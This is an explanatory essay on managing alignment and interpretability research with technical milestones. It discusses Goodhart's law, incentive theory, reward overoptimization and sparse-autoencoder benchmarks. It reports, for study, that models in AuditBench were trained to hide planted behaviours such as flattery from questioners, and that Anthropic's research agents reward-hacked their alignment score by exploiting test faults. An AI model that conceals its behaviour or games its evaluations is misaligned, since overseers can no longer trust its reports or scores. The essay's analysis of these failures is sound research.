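# Whether alignment research can be managed through technical milestones

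## What a research milestone is, and what alignment research is trying to achieve

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. Interpretability research aims to explain what an AI model computes by examining its internal activity. Much of it serves alignment, since a researcher who can follow how a model reaches its answers may notice a fault before it shows in the model's behaviour. Governments, charitable funders and AI companies pay for both and want to know whether the work is making progress. Some of them track this with milestones, a tool borrowed from engineering. A milestone is a result stated in advance, with a measure, a threshold, a date and a person or body who checks it.

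### Alignment research and interpretability

Alignment research is needed because of how developers make AI models. Developers design a training process through which a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) acquires its abilities, rather than writing those abilities line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost always do not. A model can therefore behave well on the examples its developers checked and differently elsewhere. *The Checklist*, an essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defines alignment more narrowly, as developers being able to confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. According to the essay, this takes real effort, and more of it as systems grow more powerful.

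One example of an alignment project is Anthropic's plan to check its Claude models against Claude's Constitution. This document describes the character and principles the company wants the models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the project as a goal from February 2026 with a target date of October 1, 2026. Anthropic planned to examine a representative sample of its training data, and of the rewards that shape the model's answers in training, for conflicts with the constitution. It also planned to assess the behaviour of finished models, partly with interpretability, and to test the assessment methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

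Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how one step leads to the next. A network's method can be quite unlike a person's. In a review, Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. The review defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

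*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability on one such practical goal, finding a behaviour that a model conceals. The team planted one of fourteen behaviours in each of 56 language models, then trained the models not to disclose it when questioned. Some of the models flatter the user, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but ordinary feedback to everyone else. An AI investigator talked with each model and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The team then gave it extra tools, one at a time, to see which helped. Several were interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that a person can often label.

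### The five parts of a milestone

The practice developed at DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, relied more heavily on go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, also manages its projects by milestones. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects its programme teams to deliver agreed milestones and report every quarter.

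DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* also lists eight questions for anyone who proposes a project, and the last is about the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. A usable exam has five parts, which are easiest to see in a physical product. The US Department of Energy's *Statement of Project Objectives* (2026), a template for teams it funds, includes an example about a coating that improves the performance of glass. By month 12 the team must make a 100-litre batch of the coating, apply it to a glass slide ten centimetres square, and show an improvement of more than 2 percentage points over an uncoated device. The team sends five samples to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which measures how much light passes through the centre and four corners of each. Three of the five must pass.

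The *measure* here is the light that passes through the glass, over a stated range of wavelengths. The *baseline*, the score reached without the project, is that of the uncoated device. If the template left out the baseline, good plain glass might pass with no coating. The *threshold* is a margin of 2 percentage points on three of five samples, and the *date* is month 12. The *tester* is a laboratory outside the team, so the people whose funding depends on the result do not take the measurements.

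A poor milestone for an interpretability project like AuditBench might read: *By month 12 the team will have developed interpretability tools that improve the detection of hidden behaviours in language models, and will have demonstrated them.* This specifies little besides a date, and the published results show how easily a team could meet it. One of the 56 models had a hidden bias against the regulation of AI, which the investigator identified in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. A team could truthfully present that case as its demonstration, even though sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model across the whole set.

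A better version would be longer. *At month 12, an investigator with chat access and the team's interpretability tool names the hidden behaviour in at least 10 percentage points more runs than the same investigator with chat alone, averaged over all types of model, and does no worse than chat alone on any one type. A group outside the team plants the behaviours after the team has handed over its tool, runs both conditions in the same week and grades the answers.*

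The clause about types responds to a finding by Sheshadri and colleagues. They planted behaviours by training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used either a weaker or a stronger method of training against disclosure, which gave four types of model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two types with stronger training against disclosure. A team that chose its own test models could pass on the easy type and never learn that its tool lowers success on other types. The two conditions run in the same week because the 35.5% figure comes from one particular investigator model, and a newer one might do better with chat alone.

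Even in the better version, the choice of baseline is debatable. The most successful tool in the study, which used no interpretability, had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and the investigator reached 58.0% with it. An interpretability tool that reached 50% would comfortably beat chat but still be worse at finding hidden behaviours than that tool. A funder who wants to know whether interpretability adds anything should probably use the best method without it as the baseline, though one who wants to give a young technique time to mature could defend using chat. The ten-point margin is also a judgement.

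The milestone counts discovered behaviours and does not assess the quality of the explanation, because testers would have no agreed way to measure that quality. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews the field and lists among its main problems the lack of accepted metrics for whether an interpretation is faithful to the model, complete or useful.

### Activity milestones and outcome milestones

A team meets an activity milestone by doing something, such as delivering a report or a dataset. It meets an outcome milestone only if it reaches a technical result. The Department of Energy's coating example includes both kinds. In month 1, the team only has to submit six coated units to the national laboratory for lifetime testing. In month 21, it must submit six units again, and five of them must pass.

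Activity milestones are easy to check, and early in a project they are often the only kind a team can honestly set, because there is nothing to measure yet. They show that the team is working but not whether its approach succeeds, and a project can meet many of them before anyone learns whether it does. By default, the department requires at least one milestone of either kind every quarter and at least one technical achievement every year.

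AI companies' safety goals also mix the two kinds. Anthropic (2026) counted a goal on ambitious security research as complete once it had selected and begun two projects, and a goal on data retention as complete once staff had written an internal report. Its goal on jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, was an outcome. The company wanted an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. In October 2026 it reported that the system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This goal had a measure, a human baseline and a date. Its weakness was that Anthropic both ran the comparison and judged the result.

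The goal on Claude's Constitution consisted mostly of activities: keeping the public document current, sampling the training data, running the assessments, and publishing the findings. Anthropic did much of this. The sampling found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped doing it routinely. That result is hard to interpret, because either clean data or an insensitive check would produce it. In October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment.

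### What milestones are for

Funders and companies use milestones for three purposes. The first is to decide when to release money. The Department of Energy divides long projects into budget periods, and where an award makes later work conditional, the team must meet the criteria for the current period before starting the next.

Milestones also trigger go/no-go decisions, which are scheduled choices to continue, change or stop a project on the basis of its results. The department requires one roughly every 12 to 18 months, and it wants the decision to consider the prospects of the next period as well as the success of the last. A missed milestone does not determine the decision by itself. ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), a briefing for teams in one of its programmes, describes a quarterly rating in which green means the team has fully met a milestone, yellow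 means it is a little late or slightly under the target but still likely to get there, and red means it has fallen far short. The agency's rating may differ from the team's own. When a manager does stop a project, the money usually moves to a stronger approach within the same programme, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), a comparison of six such agencies for the Dutch government. To move money this way, managers need measurable milestones, preferably ones that let them compare the competing approaches on the same scale.

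Milestones also coordinate teams that depend on one another. In the coating example, the chemists are due to produce a 1,000-litre batch in month 16 and the engineers are due to switch on a pilot coating machine in month 18, so each group can plan around the other. Anthropic gives coordination as a main reason for publishing its goals, since many of them need departments with separate managers to work together. Its alignment assessments, for example, are supposed to use interpretability work before a new model is released, and the company warned that this work might take longer than the release schedule allows.

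### Why every alignment milestone is a proxy

An engineer who wants a battery that stores more energy per kilogram can discharge a fully charged cell, record the energy that comes out and divide it by the cell's weight. This immediately measures the property the project wants to improve. Other physical properties take longer to measure directly. A coating may need to last for years outdoors, so a laboratory lifetime test serves as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the thing wanted. The coating team can still check its proxy. In the Department of Energy's example, it sends coated and uncoated units for outdoor testing from the first month, so it can eventually compare the laboratory results with how the coating holds up outdoors.

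The target of alignment research is how future, more capable models behave in situations nobody has tested. Researchers cannot measure models that do not exist yet, and a situation is no longer untested once they test it. Interpretability has the same difficulty, because its definition of understanding covers arbitrary inputs and a test can use only particular ones. Every milestone in either field is therefore a proxy, and drawing a conclusion about the target from a good score requires further assumptions.

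AuditBench assumes that behaviours researchers plant on purpose resemble those that might arise by accident in ordinary training, and that today's models resemble later ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their narrow form of training may leave traces that make the hidden behaviours easier to find, and that they do not know which of their four types of model comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. Their results support this caution, because interpretability tools that helped on one type hindered auditing on others, even though all 56 models derive from a single base model. The step from any of these models to a much more capable successor is surely larger than the differences among them.

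Measuring deployed models gives a closer proxy for alignment, but still an imperfect one. Anthropic's long-term aim for Claude's Constitution is that serious violations in real use become rare, or require a deliberate jailbreak. The company set no date for this and limited the aim to violations that Claude itself could detect, so a violation the model failed to recognise would not count. Real use covers only the situations that today's users bring. A proxy can also deteriorate, because it tends to stop tracking the goal once people or AI systems are rewarded for scoring well on it (Goodhart's law).

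## How a milestone stops tracking progress

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. People have since applied the name to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters to funders because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, testing a project twice guards against a lucky score, but not against a team that has learned how to raise the score on both tests.

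### Four ways a proxy fails

In a regressional failure, a high score comes partly from the quality being measured and partly from luck or measurement error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck and error. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes an AI research agent that searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. The agent closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect behaviour. It submitted more than 150 attempts for one of the ten, deception. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through noise, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The agent's best methods may be real improvements, but the winning score from such a search overstates how well the method works unless researchers measure it again on fresh cases.

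An extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the score beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments on a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters, with a coherence score as its target. The agent found that it could raise the score by making more and finer clusters. Some extra detail is useful, but the deep levels collapsed into clusters with a single member, which are trivially coherent and useless. The engineers had to limit the number of levels and add a separate measure of whether the clusters were usable.

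Causal failures arise when someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who improves students' marks by altering them, which teaches the students nothing. In AI safety research, one such route is to increase a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks (standard tests) across dozens of models, found that many of them correlate highly with models' general abilities and with the computing power used to train them. A team with a milestone on such a benchmark could pass by switching to a larger model. The new score would be accurate, but the team's safety research might have contributed nothing to the gain.

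An adversarial failure needs a second party who responds to the score. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the money. In research, the second party may be a team whose next grant depends on the result, or an AI system that does the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how Claude agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score ran from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the agents "reward-hacked", meaning they raised the score by exploiting faults in the test, in ways the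 researchers had not anticipated. This did not require a hidden aim, since the agents pursued the score while the researchers wanted a method that worked.

The four categories overlap, and not everyone accepts them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* considers "adversarial" too broad to be of much use and doubts that regressional failure has much to do with Goodhart's original law. The second criticism is reasonable, since Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure, and a lucky score overstates a project's value even if nobody has changed their behaviour. A funder still has to allow for luck when setting a threshold, and regressional failure is the only one of the four whose size a simple formula can predict.

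### How far a high score overstates the result

Suppose a funder scores many projects. Let V be a project's true value and E the measurement error, so the score is M = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. The funder wants to know the expected true value of a project that scores m.

Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance of V and M, a measure of how far they move together, is just var(V), the variance of V. The variance of M is var(V) + var(E). Now let k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)) and consider the quantity V − kM. Its covariance with M is var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)), which is zero. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so the score carries no information about V − kM, and that quantity averages zero whatever the score. The expected true value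 is therefore km, or in full:

E[V | M = m] = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If the two variances are equal, k is one half. A project that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, and a funder who wants an expected true value of 3 needs a score of 6. Averaging four tests with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so an average score of 3 implies an expected true value of 2.4. Running one flawed benchmark four times does not have this effect, because all four runs share the flaw.

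Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest of the four to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which here means making the correction above. These claims are compatible because nobody can remove the gap between an inexact score and the goal, but someone who knows both variances can calculate its expected size. In research, the practical difficulty is estimating those variances. An examination board can estimate them from thousands of pupils who each sit several papers, but a programme with a dozen dissimilar projects, each tested once, has very little data to use.

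A funder who cannot correct the scores can still rank the projects, because under the formula a higher score always predicts a higher true value. But this depends on the assumption about the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tails of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make harm more likely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the true value has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful.

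A small change to the example shows why tails matter. Let both variances equal 1, and suppose one project in a hundred has a fault in its scoring code that adds 10 points. A project that scores 3 still has an expected true value of about 1.5, because a project with the fault would almost never score so low. A project that scores 10 almost certainly has the fault, so its expected true value is about 0, the average for all projects. A result far above the others is therefore a reason to inspect the test before rewarding the team.

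### When the team decides where its effort goes

Error in the formula is accidental, but a team can also produce it deliberately. Suppose a team divides ten units of effort between real progress and polishing the score, for instance by tuning its method to the known test cases or choosing the model on which the method looks best. Each unit of real progress raises the score by one point, while each unit of polishing raises it by two but produces no progress. A team that does only real work scores 10, and a team that only polishes scores 20.

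Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between research, which earns one point per unit on the funder's test, and polishing, which earns two points per unit but adds no real progress. If the funder sets the threshold at 10, the team can pass by doing only research. At 15, it has to spend at least five units on polishing, which leaves at most five for research. Each further point on the threshold takes away another unit of research, and at 20 none is left. An ambitious target can therefore produce less research than a modest one, while the funder sees only higher scores. If the funder instead pays for every point, the team earns most by only polishing. If polishing were worth less than research, say half a point per unit, the team would earn most by only doing research. Much of the skill in designing a test lies in making polishing worth less than research.

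Economists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

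Their analysis is easiest to follow with a single measured task. An employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus an amount b for each unit of measured output, and the measurement contains random error with variance σ². Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer. The worker's effort t has a personal cost of ct²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, and c sets how steeply that cost rises. The worker's risk aversion, r, is how strongly the worker dislikes uncertain pay.

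The worker keeps going until the next unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at t = b/c. Employer and worker together then gain b/c in output. Against this stand b²/2c in effort and rb²σ²/2 for the discomfort of pay that depends partly on noise. The rate that makes the total as large as possible is

b = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

If measurement is perfect or the worker does not mind risk, the best rate, b, is 1, and the worker receives the full value of the extra output. When r and c are both 1, an error variance of 1 lowers b to 0.5, and a variance of 4 lowers it to 0.2. The formula implies that a funder should attach less money to a milestone with a noisier test.

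The best reward for a measurable task can be zero when the worker also has an important task that nobody can measure, whereas the single-task formula always gives some reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to check but whose care and courtesy are not. They assume that the contractor has one pool of attention to divide, will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, and produces nothing of value without some care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor moves all attention to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk and would receive the full rate of 1 under the single-task formula.

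Much of this fits a research grant. Researchers divide limited attention among many tasks, the funder cannot observe how they divide it, and most of them would do some research without a bonus. The model needs that last assumption because a fixed payment would otherwise buy no work. Some of the most valuable work, such as noticing that the field is working on the wrong question, is hard to score and easy to put off when a deadline is near.

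Other assumptions of the model fit research milestones less well. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up through persistent effort. Research results can arrive late and all at once. Pay in the model also rises steadily with the score, but a milestone usually has a cut-off, so a team just below it has a strong reason to push and a team far above or below it has hardly any. The zero rate depends on the unmeasured work being indispensable and competing directly with the measured work. If the two help each other, the best rate goes up. For example, a team that needs reliable software before it can run any experiment probably loses little from a milestone on the software.

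A best incentive rate of zero is no argument against measuring, because the model is about motivating effort, whereas a funder wants to learn whether an approach works. A programme can run a test every quarter and attach no money to the score, which keeps the information and removes most of the reason to polish results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A funder could similarly pay for test-building and software engineering under a contract with firm milestones, and for exploratory interpretability under a grant with few.

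### What happens as optimisation continues

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how such a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for as a language model is trained harder to raise its score.

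Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

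For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula R(d) = d(α − βd), where d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning was slightly different, but the score also rose and then fell.

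The simple regressional model cannot produce this fall, because in that model the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the proxy reward model was accurate. The fall was smaller with larger proxies and more comparison data. The researchers saw no adversarial failure and expected none, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their formulas might break down with more capable models. The study's main limitation is its gold model, which leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what people want.

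The same pattern appeared in methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Longer answers tend to score better, which is a known loophole, but correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

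Not every flawed proxy leads to a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It scores every answer wrongly but ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The same paper cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The shape depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

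*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much optimisation a given proxy can support. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds no gain and risks a loss. The paper's experiments, which again used a large model in place of human judges, fitted this law closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 97% and 99%. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, doubling it requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, so 1,000 comparisons would have to become a trillion.

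These results apply to research management only by analogy, because a team does not raise its score through millions of automatic adjustments. Still, a fixed set of test cases contains only so much information about the goal, and a team that keeps tuning its method against them will eventually be fitting their quirks. The score will not show when that begins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, observes that the failure rarely looks like a collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. To know whether the peak has passed, a manager needs a second measurement that the team has not been working towards.

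### Three questions for a proposed milestone

Most of these failures are easier to prevent while the funder and the team are still writing the milestone. Three questions help.

One way to find out whether a team could meet a milestone without making progress is to ask someone outside the team to plan the easiest way to pass it. That person might switch to a larger model, submit a hundred variants and report the best, or look for a fault in the scoring code. The milestone can then require a fixed model, a fresh test of the winning variant, and a review of the scoring code. These requirements only block methods that somebody has thought of, and Anthropic's agents found others. The company concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve on without overfitting to the quirks of the test.

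A team can make progress without meeting its milestone. One clustering project had three criteria: coherence, the purity of genres within a cluster, and the typical cluster size. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the system never satisfied all three at once, and the engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted. Under a milestone that required all three, the team would have failed despite learning something useful about its design. Similarly, a correct explanation of a model may not raise the interpretability score a funder has chosen. Funders can easily overlook this problem because they see the milestones a team misses but not the work it abandons to meet them.

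A team can meet a milestone with a result that may not hold for the next generation of models. Anthropic's agents scored 0.97 on their supervision task, against 0.23 for the human researchers, a result that would have passed almost any milestone. But they achieved it with two small models, a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then vanished in production. A funder can partly test for this by requiring the team to freeze its method and then run it on a model released afterwards, but the final payment then depends on when someone else releases a model.

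## Milestones for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers already had many scores before anyone tried to manage their work by milestones. Most of these scores are for sparse autoencoders, which the field adopted widely from 2023. In 2025, several groups tested the scores against tougher comparisons and found that a good score was weak evidence that anyone understood the model. Researchers have since built benchmarks and practical tests to replace the scores, but they disagree about how far such tests should direct the work.

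### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover those patterns.

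It has two halves. The encoder turns the list x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from z as well as it can. Researchers often make z 32 times as long as x, which for Gemma-2-2B means 73,728 entries. They call each entry a latent. Every latent has its own pattern, and the decoder adds up the patterns of the few that are active. In the basic form,

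z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts A, a, B and b to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. If training goes well, a person can read the passages on which a latent is active and give it a label such as "legal terminology". But nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses, so researchers cannot check whether the latents match them.

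They relied on three substitutes. One is reconstruction, which they often report as explained variance, where 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the rebuilt activations replace its own. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2 with its own activations, 10 with zeros in their place and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. Zeros raise the error by 8, and the autoencoder recovers 7.6 of that, for a score of 0.95.

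Sparsity is the average number of active latents per token, usually between 20 and 200. The third substitute is the automated explanation score. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score depends on how often the predictions are right. In an encouraging early result, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that latents consistently beat the comparison methods, even on randomly chosen passages instead of the ones that activated them most.

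### High scores from networks that learned nothing

A good way to test a score is to apply it where it should be low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models built on the transformer, the standard design for such models. The team trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies whose learned values it had replaced with random numbers. It then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter model write and test explanations of them.

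In the larger models, latents from a random network, which has learned nothing about language, received explanation scores close to those from the trained network. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The explanation test could give low scores, since a control that replaced every incoming token with random noise scored near chance. In the smallest models, explanation scores separated trained from random networks fairly well, so a team that validated its score on a small model could have trusted it too much on a large one.

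Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network preserves or even sharpens this structure. They also found a measure that distinguished trained models from random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers conclude that the average explanation score cannot establish that autoencoders learn something from trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing.

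In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known patterns. About 20 patterns were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four autoencoders reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four would have met a milestone of 70% explained variance.

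The same team then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether researchers could edit one fact in the model without disturbing others. One of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal, because its patterns could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. The comparison therefore shows that full training made little difference to these scores, but it doesn't show that random patterns would do just as well.

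A programme manager can use a randomised model as a baseline, much like the uncoated slide in the Department of Energy's example. A milestone on explanation scores should require a margin over the same method applied to a randomised model, rather than an absolute score. Even then, the average is easy to manipulate. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an autoencoder in which most latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while a small remainder carries all the information needed to rebuild the activations. The average score is excellent because almost every latent is easy to explain, but the few that carry this information are hard to explain. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would expose this design.

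### Benchmarks that compare methods

If single scores mislead, researchers could use several. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight measures. One of the practical measures tested whether an autoencoder keeps two facts separate. The researchers tried to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

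The ranking of the autoencoder types depended on the measure. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, were slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction for a given sparsity. They were clearly better at keeping concepts separate, and their lead grew as the autoencoders got larger. A programme with a reconstruction milestone might have stopped this line of work in its first year. Increasing the size of the other types from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved their reconstruction and explanation scores but made most of them worse at isolating a concept.

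Part of the reason is a fault called feature absorption. A latent for words that start with S may be active on 95% of such words but not on the rest, where a narrower latent represents both its own feature and the starting letter. The penalty on active latents encourages this, since one latent is then active instead of two. So an autoencoder can become sparser, which counts as progress on one of the original scores, while its labels become less accurate.

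Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their eight measures into one number because any weighting would be arbitrary. This is sensible for researchers but awkward for a funder, because a team with eight scores can usually report an improvement in one. The milestone therefore has to name the measure in advance. Even then, a result on that measure might not hold for a different model. For example, the Matryoshka advantage on one of the separation measures appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

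*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with methods that do not use them. One task was to detect whether a passage contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was steering, or making a model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts. A language model also gave each steering answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low.

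The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
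| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The autoencoder did worse than a word count at detection and far worse than prompting at steering. However, choosing the latent with labelled examples brought its detection almost level with the best methods (fifth row). Much of the original problem therefore came from the labels, which were produced by an automatic pipeline that favoured single words over broader ideas, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised pipeline and came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a common method of adjusting a model by further training. LoRA had averaged 0.615 on steering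 in the 2025 results. That would be a large improvement for the autoencoder, though still well short of prompting.

Missing an AxBench milestone in 2025 would therefore have been a poor reason to abandon autoencoders permanently. Meeting it would not prove much about interpretability either, because the easiest way to pass the steering task is to write a prompt, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between autoencoders' explanation scores and their steering scores. This means that when two autoencoders differ on both scores, the more interpretable one is also better at steering in roughly 65% of cases.

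AxBench also contains a small example of a moving baseline, one that rises during a project because AI models improve. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's score fell from 0.57 to 0.52. A team that planned its work on the small model and promised to match prompting would have faced a target about 50% higher on the larger one, even though the milestone was the same.

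*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) instead scores methods on how well they locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, across four tasks and five models. In one track, entrants try to find the circuit, meaning the parts of the model and the connections between them that matter most for a task. The organisers measure how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the whole model's behaviour, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce it closely.

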